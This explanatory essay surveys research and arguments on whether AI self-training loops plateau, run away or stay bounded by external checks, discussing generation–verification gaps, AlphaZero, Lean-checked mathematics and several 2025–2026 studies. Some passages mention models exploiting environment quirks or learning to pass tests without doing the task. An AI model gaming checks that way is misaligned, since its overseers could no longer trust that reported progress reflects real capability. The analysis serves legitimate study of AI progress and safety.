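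A puzzle can also be too hard to learn from. If every attempt fails, all the attempts earn the same score, and the model has no better answers to imitate. A program can generate factoring puzzles of any size, but a model won't learn to factor 600-digit numbers by failing at them. Practice therefore works only on puzzles the model sometimes solves, and the cycle continues only if solving those helps the model start solving harder ones. The textbook example makes this plausible for the next few steps, but the cycle could still stop, since the next useful puzzle might require an idea that none of the solvable ones teaches.

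### Expertise, computing power and specialisation

The sceptic's main reservation is that every domain may require its own expertise. Choosing the right lessons in chemistry may have little in common with choosing them in law. Some debugging skills generalise, such as noticing that a training run has become unstable. But noticing that a model scores well only by exploiting a quirk in the environment takes knowledge of the real task. The sceptic makes an exception for the few domains where a simple measure of success captures everything important.

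This is a good objection to the idea that an AI could teach itself anything by mastering one general skill. It is weaker against the textbook argument, which requires only enough expertise for the next step. The sceptic concedes that this step-by-step picture "seems plausible". The difficulty is greatest at the start of a new domain. A model that knows nothing about a field cannot pose a useful puzzle or recognise a good answer, so it needs people, or text written by people, to get started. Scoring errors remain a danger later, because a model that has learned something false will use it to set the next puzzles.

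The sceptic also expects computing power to limit progress, particularly if AI systems still need much more practice than people do to learn a new task. This reply does not establish a plateau, since the model can keep acquiring skills for as long as somebody pays for the computation. It counts much more strongly against runaway improvement, which by definition has to occur with computing power held fixed. If every skill takes the same amount of computation to learn, a fixed stock of computers produces the same number of new skills each year, so progress is steady. Progress would accelerate only if the skills already learned reduced the computation needed for the next ones faster than their intrinsic difficulty increased it. The textbook argument gives a reason to expect further skills, but it doesn't show that they will take less computation to learn.

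Finally, the sceptic thinks the gains may be spread over many specialised systems. Teaching a skill to the first AI takes a lot of resources. Teaching it to a second takes fewer, and training the second to delegate to the first may take fewer still. The sceptic still expects an "explosion" of capabilities in such a world, so this is not an argument for a plateau.

Specialisation changes how one capability could open gaps elsewhere, because training one model doesn't change the parameters of any other. A mathematics specialist can widen a physics model's gap only if the physics model's developers use the specialist, for example to check the calculations in physics answers. That check is external verification, so the physics model would no longer be improving in a closed loop, even though no person was involved.

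### One skill at a time

If new capabilities readily opened gaps elsewhere, companies should not need to train each skill separately. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of companies building environments for particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or using Excel to write financial models. It points out that people do not have to practice with every piece of software they might use.

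*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives the fullest reply to the view. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they practise, and cites an account by Mechanize, a company that builds environments. In that account, an engineer spends a week on each environment to fix a single failure seen in a leading model. Automating AI research would not by itself end this piecemeal pattern, because the new systems would still need something to practise on.

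Reed doubts that AI systems shut inside a data centre could supply it. They could not judge success at tasks they did not yet understand, so they might raise their test scores without getting better at the tasks. Even in programming, Reed notes, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automated graders accept on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix bugs in real programs. Most other work doesn't have an automatic grader even that good.

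Reed adds that for most tasks, the text that models learn from contains descriptions and advice rather than a record of somebody doing the task. Claude, Anthropic's model, can write compellingly about the board game Dominion without being great at playing it. This weakens the textbook example, because a textbook is also a description. A model could learn enough from it to pose plausible questions about negotiation and still not know which answers would win over the other side.

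An AI that could learn quickly on the job would not need to master everything in advance, which would get around the shortage of problems. But Reed argues that researchers, human or artificial, would face that same shortage while developing such an AI, because they would need a varied set of real problems to find out which learning method worked best.

However, the piecemeal pattern is weaker evidence than it first appears, because companies might build an environment for each skill even if skills transferred well. Training a skill directly is quicker than waiting for it to emerge as a by-product. Reed admits that reinforcement learning may generalise better than the Mechanize account implies, but would have expected AI companies to show this by now.

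The proponent on LessWrong draws the opposite conclusion from the same pattern. If progress consists of building one environment after another, automating that routine work might be enough. A comment on *Sparks of RSI?* (RSI means recursive self-improvement) similarly argues that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards is the only method that currently teaches language models a wide variety of deep skills, so an AI that could apply the method to AI systems might be able to improve itself without a fixed limit.

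People who follow AI progress closely disagree about how much to expect from better reinforcement learning (RL) environments. *Trust me bro just one more RL scale*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly dismisses the argument that they will push progress above its existing trend. It adds that the trend is already fast, and extrapolates that within three years AI systems would be able to complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month. A reader of Redwood's blog objected that AI systems might build the environments themselves, and called this a plausible route to recursive self-improvement.

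The disagreement is about whether building environments is one skill or many. If it is one skill, learning it could let an AI open gaps in every domain at once. If each field requires fresh expertise, as Reed and the LessWrong sceptic believe, an AI that automated the engineer's week of work would still have to acquire that expertise.

### Gaps that appear in larger models

Experiments by Song and colleagues show that a generation–verification gap can appear as models become more capable. The table gives their full sudoku test results for the Qwen-2 family.

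| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy before filtering (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| 7 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| 72 | 8.8 | 17.0 | 20.8 |

The three smaller models could not have begun a closed loop on sudoku, but the largest had a gap almost twice its initial accuracy. Song and colleagues saw the same contrast in other families, with substantial gaps only in the largest models, such as Qwen-1.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B. The table includes no models between 7 and 72 billion parameters, so it cannot show whether the gap appears suddenly or gradually.

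Song and colleagues found a smoother trend on mathematics problems, where the relative gap rose with the computation used for pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text. They conjecture that the gap rises linearly with the logarithm of that computation, with a different slope for each model family. The trend appeared only with certain verification methods, such as having the model reason about an answer and then score it from 1 to 10.

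The absolute gap showed no similar trend, which is possible because better models have less room for improvement. If all problems are equally hard, a model with 40% accuracy and a relative gap of 20% can gain 12 points from filtering, while one with 80% accuracy and a relative gap of 30% can gain only 6. Stronger generators shrink the gap, but larger verifiers widened it when the generator stayed the same.

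The age of these models is one limitation, but a more serious one is that the larger models owed their better judgement to more pre-training, and pre-training text comes largely from people. The results therefore show that capability acquired from outside can open a gap, but not whether a self-training loop's own gains can do so. Song and colleagues did not test this, for example by training a model on its own accepted mathematics answers and measuring its sudoku gap before and after. In the repeated rounds they did run, the gaps of large models closed about as quickly as those of small ones.

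Even if the logarithmic trend holds, it does not produce runaway improvement by itself. If every tenfold increase in computation adds 5 percentage points to the relative gap, raising it from 10% to 30% takes four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the original computation. With a fixed stock of computers, each equal step takes roughly ten times as long as all the training before it, so the rise soon becomes very slow. If the computation used for training grows exponentially, the relative gap rises at a steady pace until it approaches its maximum of 100%. Acceleration with fixed computing power would require something else, such as models that discover how to use computation far more efficiently.

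### A model with many domains

A small mathematical model can show how strongly progress in one domain would have to aid progress in others for improvement to continue. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose there are *n* domains, each with its own gap. Training closes each gap at a rate *a* in proportion to its size and turns the part it closes into accuracy. Progress in each domain also widens every other gap at a rate *c*, because it improves the model's judgement there by more than it improves the answers. If G_i is the gap in domain *i*, then

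dG_i/dt = −aG_i + c × (the sum of the gaps in all other domains)

Now add up these equations over all the domains. Each gap appears once multiplied by −a and n − 1 times multiplied by *c*, so the summed gap S obeys

dS/dt = −(a − (n − 1)c)S

This has the same form as Sun and colleagues' simplified solver–verifier equation, except that other domains, rather than the verifier's own progress, now replenish the gap.

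Let *g* be the initial summed gap. If *a* > (*n* − 1)*c*, the summed gap decays exponentially, and its integral over time is *g*/(*a* − (*n* − 1)*c*). Training converts the gap into accuracy at rate *a*, so the total gain in accuracy is *a* times this integral. The table uses *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, with the same *g* in every row.

| Domains | Rate at which the summed gap shrinks | Summed gap integrated over time | Total gain in accuracy |
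|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2g | g |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.5g | 1.25g |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3.3g | 1.7g |
| 5 | 0.1 | 10g | 5g |
| 6 | 0 | No limit | No limit, at a steady pace |
| 7 | −0.1 (it grows) | No limit | No limit, at an accelerating pace |

With these numbers, each point of accuracy gained in one domain adds 0.2 points (c divided by *a*) to the gap in every other. With two domains, the first point leads to another 0.2 points, then 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25. With six, each point gained adds 0.2 points to the gap in each of the other five, which replaces the gap that training just used up. The summed gap then stays constant, and the model improves steadily. With seven, the summed gap grows, doubling about every seven units of time.

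Transfer therefore removes the plateau only above the threshold. Below it, a model with five domains still reaches a plateau, but it gains five times as much as it would from the same initial gap in one domain and takes five times as long to level off. Someone watching the early rounds could easily mistake this for endless improvement.

Whether improvement runs away depends on (n − 1)c, the rate at which progress in one domain opens gaps in all the others combined, not on the number of domains alone. Counting algebra and geometry as two domains instead of one raises *n* but creates no new transfer. If progress in each domain helps only a few related ones, adding more domains leaves the combined rate unchanged.

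Not every kind of transfer counts towards *c*. If practice in mathematics improved a model's physics answers but left its judgement of those answers unchanged, the physics gap would tend to narrow even as accuracy rose. Measuring only accuracy in the second domain is therefore not enough to show whether transfer is above the threshold.

The model also assumes that every domain helps every other equally. If help flows in only one direction, runaway improvement is impossible, however strong the help is. Imagine that progress in building training environments opens gaps in 99 other domains, each at a rate of 0.1, but nothing learned in those domains makes the AI better at building environments. An initial gap of *g* in that one skill produces a total gain of about 21*g*, and then improvement stops. If progress in the other domains also opens gaps in environment building at the same rate, 25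 of them are enough to reach the threshold for runaway improvement. So even if AI systems learn to build environments for every field, runaway improvement in this model depends on whether the skills they gain make them better at building environments. With unequal transfer, a small cluster of closely linked domains could also be above the threshold while the rest level off.

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so improvement on any fixed set of problems must eventually stop, even above the threshold. The equations do not include this limit. To keep improving, the model would need a supply of new domains or harder problems, as assumed in the textbook argument.

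The equations also leave out the computation that training requires. If developers split a fixed amount of computation evenly among the domains, both *a* and *c* fall to 1/n of their former values. The threshold stays the same, but with seven domains the summed gap takes nearly 50 units of time to double instead of 7. Growth would be slower still if each harder problem took more computation to learn.

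Finally, *a* and *c* are unlikely to stay constant. *The Low Hanging Fruit of AI Self Improvement* describes self-improvement as an S-shaped curve. AI systems are too weak to help much at first, then progress becomes "super-critical", and eventually further improvements become very hard to find. In the many-domain model, transfer would rise above the threshold and later fall below it, so progress would accelerate and then plateau.

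## The case that external checks set the limit

The argument for a plateau assumes that nothing outside the loop improves the verifier, while the argument from new gaps depends on the model being able to improve it alone. In many practical loops, however, an answer key, a test suite or a person supplies the scores, so the loop can continue long after the model's own judgement would have stopped being good enough. On the view that external checks set the limit, such a loop continues as far as reliable outside checks extend, rather than stopping for good or running away. Beyond that point, it has the same limits as a closed loop.

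### From proof checkers to self-assessment

Chen and colleagues rank checks on four levels of reliability, with formal verifiers at the top. One example is the checker for Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, which accepts a proof only if every step follows logically. A loop that trains only on accepted proofs never learns from an invalid one. Some theorem-proving systems use such a checker for a kind of self-play, in which a model invents conjectures and then tries to prove them.

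The second level is execution feedback, or running a program to see whether it passes its tests or how fast it finishes. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that rewrites programs to improve them, relies on it. Passing tests doesn't prove that a program is correct, and a model trained in a loop against the same tests for long enough tends to learn to pass them without doing the task.

Learned judges, models that score answers, are on the third level. In the self-rewarding scheme of Yuan and colleagues, the language model graded its own answers, so its grades could be no better than its understanding. Intrinsic signals, such as a model's confidence or the agreement among its answers, are the least reliable. One of them, majority voting, led the model of Shafayat and colleagues to give almost every problem the same answer.

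The least reliable checks apply to the widest range of questions. A model can rate its confidence in any answer, but formal checkers can test few answers outside mathematics and software.

Chen and colleagues claim that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the checks are more reliable. They call this a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". They drew it from papers that don't measure improvement on a common scale, so it can't predict how much a loop would gain from a better check.

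Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) come closer to a measurement in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*. They placed 22 fields on a five-step scale by how people check practical work in each: by running tests or matching exact answers, by simulation, by reproducing a published result, by carrying out a procedure with an instrument, or by expert grading with no settled right answer. They then counted the self-improving systems researchers had built in each field. Of the 55 systems, 53 were in fields on the first three steps. The number of systems fell steeply as checking got harder, with a rank correlation of −0.75.

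Tan and colleagues argue that self-improvement depends more on verification than on capability. Fields where models score well on knowledge tests also have more self-improving systems (a correlation of 0.64). But when they held the ladder step constant across the 17 fields with such scores, the correlation fell to 0.45 and was no longer statistically significant. The correlation between ladder step and self-improving systems was still −0.67 after they controlled for capability. In economics, clinical decision support, law, history and philosophy, models score between 68% and 81% on knowledge tests, about as well as in fields where self-improvement works. Yet the only self-improving system in any of these five fields is a narrow one in law. Robotic manipulation has one despite a capability score of about 13%.

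This is good evidence about where people build such systems, but weaker evidence about where the systems could work. Researchers prefer fields where results are easy to test because experiments there are quick, so the same pattern would appear even if a loop in law would succeed. Seventeen fields are also too few to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.45 from one of 0.67. The capability scores are also poor measures of practical skill. Tan and colleagues compared six pairs of tests and found that models scored 35 to 83 points lower on practical work than on recall.

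### What rules and running programs add

AlphaZero shows how far a loop can go with a reliable check. This DeepMind program learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from the rules and a neural network with random settings. In each position, the network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search procedure then used the rules to look ahead, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. At the end of the game, the rules determined the winner. Training adjusted the network to predict both the moves the search selected and the final result, so the program played the next games better. AlphaZero eventually beat the strongest earlier programs.

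The rules of the game determined whether AlphaZero had won, whatever its network had predicted, so its training loop was not closed even though it generated all its own games. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) use self-play to distinguish working without human help from working without outside correction, which people often confuse. AlphaZero worked without human help but still relied on outside correction from the rules.

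The rules supplied new information in every game, even though they already determined the result of every possible game. Zenil and colleagues explain how this can happen with an example. Suppose that one entry in a list of 1,024 is marked, and it is equally likely to be any of them. The list determines the position of the mark, which takes 10 bits to state. Someone who reads half the list finds the mark half the time and otherwise rules out half the positions, which gives 5.5 bits on average. Reading further tells them more, even though the list hasn't changed. Similarly, playing out a game reveals consequences of the rules that the network could not work out without playing.

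FunSearch, another DeepMind system, applies this to programs. A language model writes short programs, a computer runs and scores them, and the model receives the best ones to build on in its next attempts. FunSearch improved the known bounds for the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a certain high-dimensional grid without any three lying on a line. AlphaEvolve extends the method to larger programs. According to Chen and colleagues, Google has used AlphaEvolve's discoveries to speed up matrix multiplication, schedule work in data centres and simplify chip circuits.

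Both systems produced better programs than their language models could write in one try, because running the programs identified the rare good ones and later attempts built on them. But neither system retrained its language model. Only the collection of programs improved, so these results show the value of search with a reliable score and only indirectly support claims about self-training. People also had to write the scoring programs.

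AlphaZero also had an opponent that improved along with it, an advantage most language-model loops lack. This kept the results of its games uncertain at every level of skill, and a reliable verdict carries the most information when the result is hard to predict. If a model is right 40% of the time, learning whether an answer is right provides 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of one. At 1% it provides 0.08 bits, and if the model never succeeds, it provides none. A fixed set of mathematics problems doesn't get harder as the model improves, and the model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves.

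Reliable checks are not enough to keep a self-training loop improving. In puzzle experiments by Qi and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B levelled off at about 53% even when an oracle supplied the labels in the last stage of training.

### Mathematics with and without a machine check

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by a model it had not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts cover 372 families of related results, and the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

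Lean can confirm that a formal proof is valid without anyone reading it, but results without a formal proof need human readers. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of these manuscripts because of a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that the error invalidated a central argument and a construction that two derived papers used. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the errors, while Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries about the proofs that Lean has not checked, which are more than half of the total.

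The manuscripts did not come from a self-training loop. In such a loop, a developer could train the next model on the Lean-checked proofs immediately, but would have to wait for mathematicians to check the rest or risk teaching the model false results. The withdrawn papers show how one mistake can spread to work that builds on it.

Even a formal proof needs some checking by people. In September, OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written argument. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, but not the one in the paper. Lean checks that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but people still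 have to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended.

Lean also cannot check whether a result is worth having. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking compares checks for a given goal but does not help anyone choose the goal. A loop could therefore pass every check while working on questions that no longer matter.

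### Two controlled comparisons

Two experiments compare the same process with and without outside information. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had three small models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) revise their own answers for ten rounds. The 144 runs covered arithmetic, programming, explanation and reflection. The model worked alone in half the runs and received one outside check in round three, such as a calculation or a factual check, in the rest.

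DeVilling measured how much the text changed between versions, with 0 meaning no change. For models working alone, the average change fell 55%, from 0.193 in rounds one and two to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. Their accuracy on arithmetic and programming stayed level or declined slightly. In the runs with a check, the change rose 28%, from 0.148 in round two to 0.190 in round four, just after the check.

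Chen and colleagues describe DeVilling's experiment as a demonstration of their thesis, in which one check restored progress. But DeVilling reports only that the text changed more after the check, which doesn't show that the answers got better. A model that has just received new material will probably change its text whether or not its answers improve. The prompts also told the models not to add new information except at the check, so the instructions may explain part of the decline. And the models only revised their answers, without any retraining between rounds.

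Zenil and colleagues did measure accuracy, though without a language model. Their learner saw the first eight bits of a binary string and had to identify the rule that generated it. The experiment used 48 hidden rules from a collection of 11,250. In each of 14 rounds, the learner added one more bit to its evidence, and the loops differed only in where that bit came from.

| Source of the new bit | Accuracy on 64 later bits (%) | Rules recovered exactly (%) | Average rounds to recovery |
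|---|---|---|---|
| The learner's own prediction | 53.8 | 2.1 | 14.7 |
| The true value at a random position | 99.0 | 87.5 | 7.3 |
| The true value where the learner was least certain | 100 | 100 | 5.0 |

(The averages count a rule that the learner never recovered as 15 rounds.)

The self-trained learner did little better than guessing, while the two learners with outside information were about 45 points more accurate. All three fit the evidence they had accepted perfectly. The self-trained learner was almost bound to, because a bit predicted by its preferred rule always fits that rule and so can never eliminate it.

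The size of the gain does not carry over to language models. The toy experiment's closed loop accepted every prediction it made, so it had no generation–verification gap to exploit. Language models can often tell some of their good answers from their bad ones, and the closed loop of Qi and colleagues gained 13 points before it levelled off. The toy experiment's "verifier" also supplied the true bit, which is new data. Rejecting a guess reveals the right answer when there are only two possible values, but rejecting a 20-page proof leaves countless other proofs to try. The warning that internal agreement is no sign of progress should still generalise. The oracle comparison of Qi and colleagues is better evidence of how much a loop loses by relying on a model's own verdicts, because it used real language models and changed only the source of the labels.

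### How much outside information is enough

A loop can also mix outside data with the model's own output. Chen and colleagues credit Zenil with the claim that such a loop degenerates if the outside share shrinks towards zero. Zenil and colleagues now consider this too strong, and a short calculation shows why. Let P be the distribution that the model should match, Q(t) the model's distribution after *t* rounds, and α(t) the outside share of the next round's training data. If training reproduces the mixture exactly, then

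Q(t+1) = α(t)P + [1 − α(t)]Q(t)

Each round multiplies the remaining difference between the model and P by 1 − α(t). The difference eventually disappears if the shares α(t) sum to infinity, which can happen even if they shrink towards zero.

| Outside share in successive rounds | Difference left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 35% | Less than 0.01% | None |
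| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... | 9% | 1% | None |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ... | 55% | 50% | 50% |

The share of outside data approaches zero in both of the last two rows, but the model keeps half of its original error forever only in the last row. A loop could therefore come to rely almost entirely on its own output and still correct itself, as long as outside data does not decline too quickly.

The calculation describes learning from a fixed source, such as human writing. A model that learns this way can match the source but never surpass it. AlphaZero had no better player to copy, and improved because the rules of the game scored whatever it tried. For loops like AlphaZero's, Chen and colleagues list the minimum amount of outside checking as an open problem.

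### The Goodhart Singularity

An AI system needs only computing power to play more games of chess or run a program more times, but computing power alone doesn't reveal how patients respond to a drug or whom voters will elect. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed uses this difference to forecast what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research inside a data centre that had little contact with the rest of the economy. Reed expects the systems' benchmark scores to soar while their abilities outside the laboratory lag far behind, so that they would only appear to approach superintelligence. Many other forecasts predict that superintelligence in every field would soon follow such a takeover.

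Reed argues that even algorithms that need much less data would not help with most tasks, because the relevant data does not exist. For comparison, Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, bringing AI to its current level at programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. On this argument, most other kinds of work still lack data like that which the internet provided for programming.

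Reed's doubt that AI systems could judge tasks they do not yet understand also applies to another reply, that they could simulate the missing experience. No test inside a data centre can show that a model has become better at winning elections, because only voters decide elections. Reed also offers a more speculative argument, borrowed from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Markets reveal what people want through their choices, and some of those preferences don't exist in any recorded form until people face the choice, so a simulator would lack this information however intelligent it was.

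If Reed is right, AI will gain skills outside programming as companies deploy it, watch it fail and collect the results. Organisations that hold records of real work would have more bargaining power than they realise, and policymakers may be paying too much attention to AI research inside laboratories. Reed does not claim that superintelligence is impossible, and admits that the claim about missing data is partly a guess.

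The Hayekian argument works best for tasks where success depends on other people's choices, such as pricing a new product. It has less force in engineering, where much of what matters follows from known physical laws. An AI also doesn't need perfect foresight to outperform people, who launch products and run campaigns without it.

More importantly, AI companies' customers use the models every day, and some of the results come back within minutes. Reed's argument therefore counts much more against a sudden explosion in an isolated data centre than against rapid progress by a company with millions of users. Reed also makes an exception for programming and for some legal, marketing and communications work, where AI companies are their own customers. Since programming is a large part of AI research, this exception covers much of the work a self-improving AI would need to do, though slow experiments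 could still limit its progress.

### Making checks cheaper

The strongest reply to the view that external checks set the limit is that they do, but the limit isn't fixed. Many valuable tasks are already easy to check. For example, engineers have used AlphaEvolve's method to rearrange the code that runs in large data centres and to speed up encryption software, and a computer can measure both results directly.

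AI is also making some checks faster. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its Navier–Stokes solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. In October, OpenAI's systems generated a proof about the behaviour of waves and formalised it in Lean the next day, as RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* reports. Lean rejects any invalid step, so the AI that writes a formal proof does not have to be trustworthy.

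The same set of announcements shows how uneven this progress is. OpenAI also claimed to have proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical foundation of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

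More capable systems may also get more out of each check. In Zenil and colleagues' experiment, the learner that chose which bit to ask about needed 30% fewer rounds than the one that received random bits. The researchers see a possible source of positive feedback here, because a better scientist designs more informative experiments. But this feedback is limited. If the 11,250 rules were spread evenly over all possible openings, the first eight bits would leave about 44 candidates, and singling one out would take five or six perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions. The learner averaged five rounds, so a cleverer one could hardly have been faster. To learn more per round, it would have needed a check that returned more than one bit.

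Simulators can replace many slow physical tests where people understand the process well. A robot can practise a movement thousands of times overnight in a simulator, but it will learn to exploit any mistake in the simulated physics. Developers therefore still need occasional trials with a real robot, though far fewer than they would without a simulator.

AI-written tests could extend checking further if the model writing them does not share the blind spots of the model being tested. Zenil and colleagues found a hint of this problem when they compared how 26 language models predicted simple digit sequences. The part of each model's behaviour that their reference class of rules could not explain was more similar within a model family (a correlation of 0.47) than between families (0.29). They chose this comparison after seeing another result, so it is exploratory, but it suggests that developers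 should be wary of using a model's close relative as an independent check.

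## Whether verification improves as fast as generation

The three views differ on how much a verifier improves as its generator improves. In Sun and colleagues' equations, there is no plateau if the verifier improves as fast as the generator. People who expect a plateau think the verifier falls behind. Those who expect new gaps think it can keep up, and those who stress external checks think it can keep up only with outside help.

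It is hard for a verifier to keep up with its generator because the generator's mistakes change as it improves. In the earlier example, the model rises from 40% to 64% in one round and, if the verifier's error rates stay the same, to 83% in the next. But the mistakes that survive the first round are probably harder to spot. If the verifier accepts half of them instead of 30%, the model reaches only 74% in the second round. A verifier can therefore get better at judging any fixed set of solutions and still accept a larger share of its generator's mistakes.

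### Evidence that verification lags

Song and colleagues separated the effects of verification and generation by having models from the Qwen-2 and Llama-2 families judge each other's answers as well as their own. They found that larger verifiers widen the gap and stronger generators shrink it. When a small model judged a larger one's answers, the gap was not reliably positive.

In a closed loop the generator and the verifier are the same model, so these two effects oppose each other. On mathematics problems, neither effect was clearly larger in the Qwen-2 family. When the models reasoned and then scored each answer from 1 to 10, the gap was 2.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.0 at 7 billion and 2.1 at 72 billion. When they used the probability of the word "Correct" as the score, the gap was 5.3, 4.7 and 2.4 points at the same sizes. Larger models have less room to improve, which accounts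 for some of the decline.

More recent models also fail to pick out many of their own correct answers, as Jain found in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML. Jain used 86 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers, and drew eight answers to each. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer on 54.7% of the problems. When it chose an answer by its own judgement, it was right on only 41.9%, and so recovered 36% of its sampling headroom. If *s* is its accuracy on a single answer, then

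(41.9 − s) / (54.7 − s) = 0.36

which makes *s* about 35%. The model's judgement therefore added about 7 points and left nearly 13 unrecovered. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 43% of its headroom. Of the two, the stronger generator left more points unrecovered, and Jain concludes that the shortfall widens with capability.

If each improvement in the generator added to the correct answers that the model cannot recognise, the verifier would fall behind the generator, causing a closed loop to plateau.

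However, a larger shortfall doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gain. A model that recovers half of its 40 points of headroom falls 20 points short, more than GPT-5.4-mini does, but it also gains 20 points. Jain's claim about capability is also based on one comparison between two models, in a small study by a single author. Jain reports that a stronger verifier from another model family raised accuracy by 3.5 points and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3, but with 86 problems, those are differences of three problems and two.

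Models differ less at checking proofs than one might expect. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of a verifier's success rates on sound proofs and on flawed ones. It ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, to 87.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models typically erred by accepting flawed proofs, which is more damaging in a self-training loop than rejecting sound ones because it puts false reasoning into the training data. The leading models were also more consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly, which makes a single verdict more dependable but leaves fewer random errors for repeated checks to correct.

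### Training one skill and testing the other

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's judgement changes as it learns to solve problems, which comparisons between models cannot show. (This is a different team from the Chen, Wang and Qu who wrote the survey of self-improvement.) They trained one copy of each of three Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and another copy only to judge whether its own solutions were correct. They then had every copy judge solutions written by a separate model from DeepSeek.

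| Parameters (billions) | Judging accuracy before training (%) | After training to solve (%) | After training to judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Yuxin Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not bring a matching improvement in judgement. The two smaller models support this, since judging accuracy barely changed in one and fell in the other. The largest model fits the conclusion less well, because learning to solve raised its judging accuracy by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained from learning to judge. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the lag may be partly a weakness of small models.

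The reverse effect, in which learning to judge answers improves problem solving, was strong at every model size. Models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them. Averaged over six tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter judge scored 21.7% and the solver 20.2%. At 7 billion parameters, the judge scored 38.4% and the solver 38.9%. The larger judge also needed only about a quarter as much text to reach its answers.

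Training a model's judgement can also improve its answers, and developers need not wait for judgement to improve as a by-product. But both kinds of training relied on an answer key, which showed whether each of the judge's verdicts was right. The judge was also never trained on problems where all the model's answers were wrong, because the researchers discarded them.

*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) also argues, on theoretical grounds, for strengthening the verifier rather than the generator. It derives two conditions under which an update can be expected to improve a model. The model's internal score has to agree well enough with true quality, and the combined noise from generating and judging has to be small enough. When the same model does both jobs, its judgements tend to be as noisy as its answers, and self-correction typically fails to keep producing gains.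 The conditions are together sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that violates them might still improve.

A model can also improve its verification by using more computation. Song and colleagues found that three verification methods made rather different errors. Keeping only the answers that all three accepted raised the gap for Qwen-2 72B from 2.5 points with the best single method to 3.7. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) had Qwen3-4B prepare its own training data, varying the number of answers per problem and the strictness of verification. The setting that used the most computation, with eight answers and the strictest checking, gave the best results, a gain of 10.0 points on the 2026 AIME and 6.7 on HMMT. An AIME year has only 30 problems, so ten points equals three problems. Even the strictest checking does not remove the verifier's systematic errors.

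### Learning from a better-informed copy

An answer key can be used to train a verifier to recognize wrong solutions, but not to locate the errors in them. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) found a way to train a verifier to locate errors without a person marking them.

In this method, one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a problem, an attempted solution and a correct reference solution, and writes a critique of the attempt. The reference lets the teacher compare two solutions instead of solving the problem, and the model is much more reliable at comparing. The student receives only the problem and the attempt, both during training and afterward. Training makes the student's critiques more like the teacher's, and also rewards the student when its overall verdict agrees with the answer key.

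Wu and Raghunathan applied the method to Qwen3-8B on difficult problems from DAPO, letting a generator revise each solution in response to critiques for up to 20 rounds. When the verifier was untrained, its scores kept rising while accuracy stagnated. The trained verifier roughly doubled final accuracy on these problems. On the hardest science questions, the generator solved 1.5% alone and 21.0% with the trained verifier. A Qwen model about 30 times as large solved 8.0% in a single attempt.

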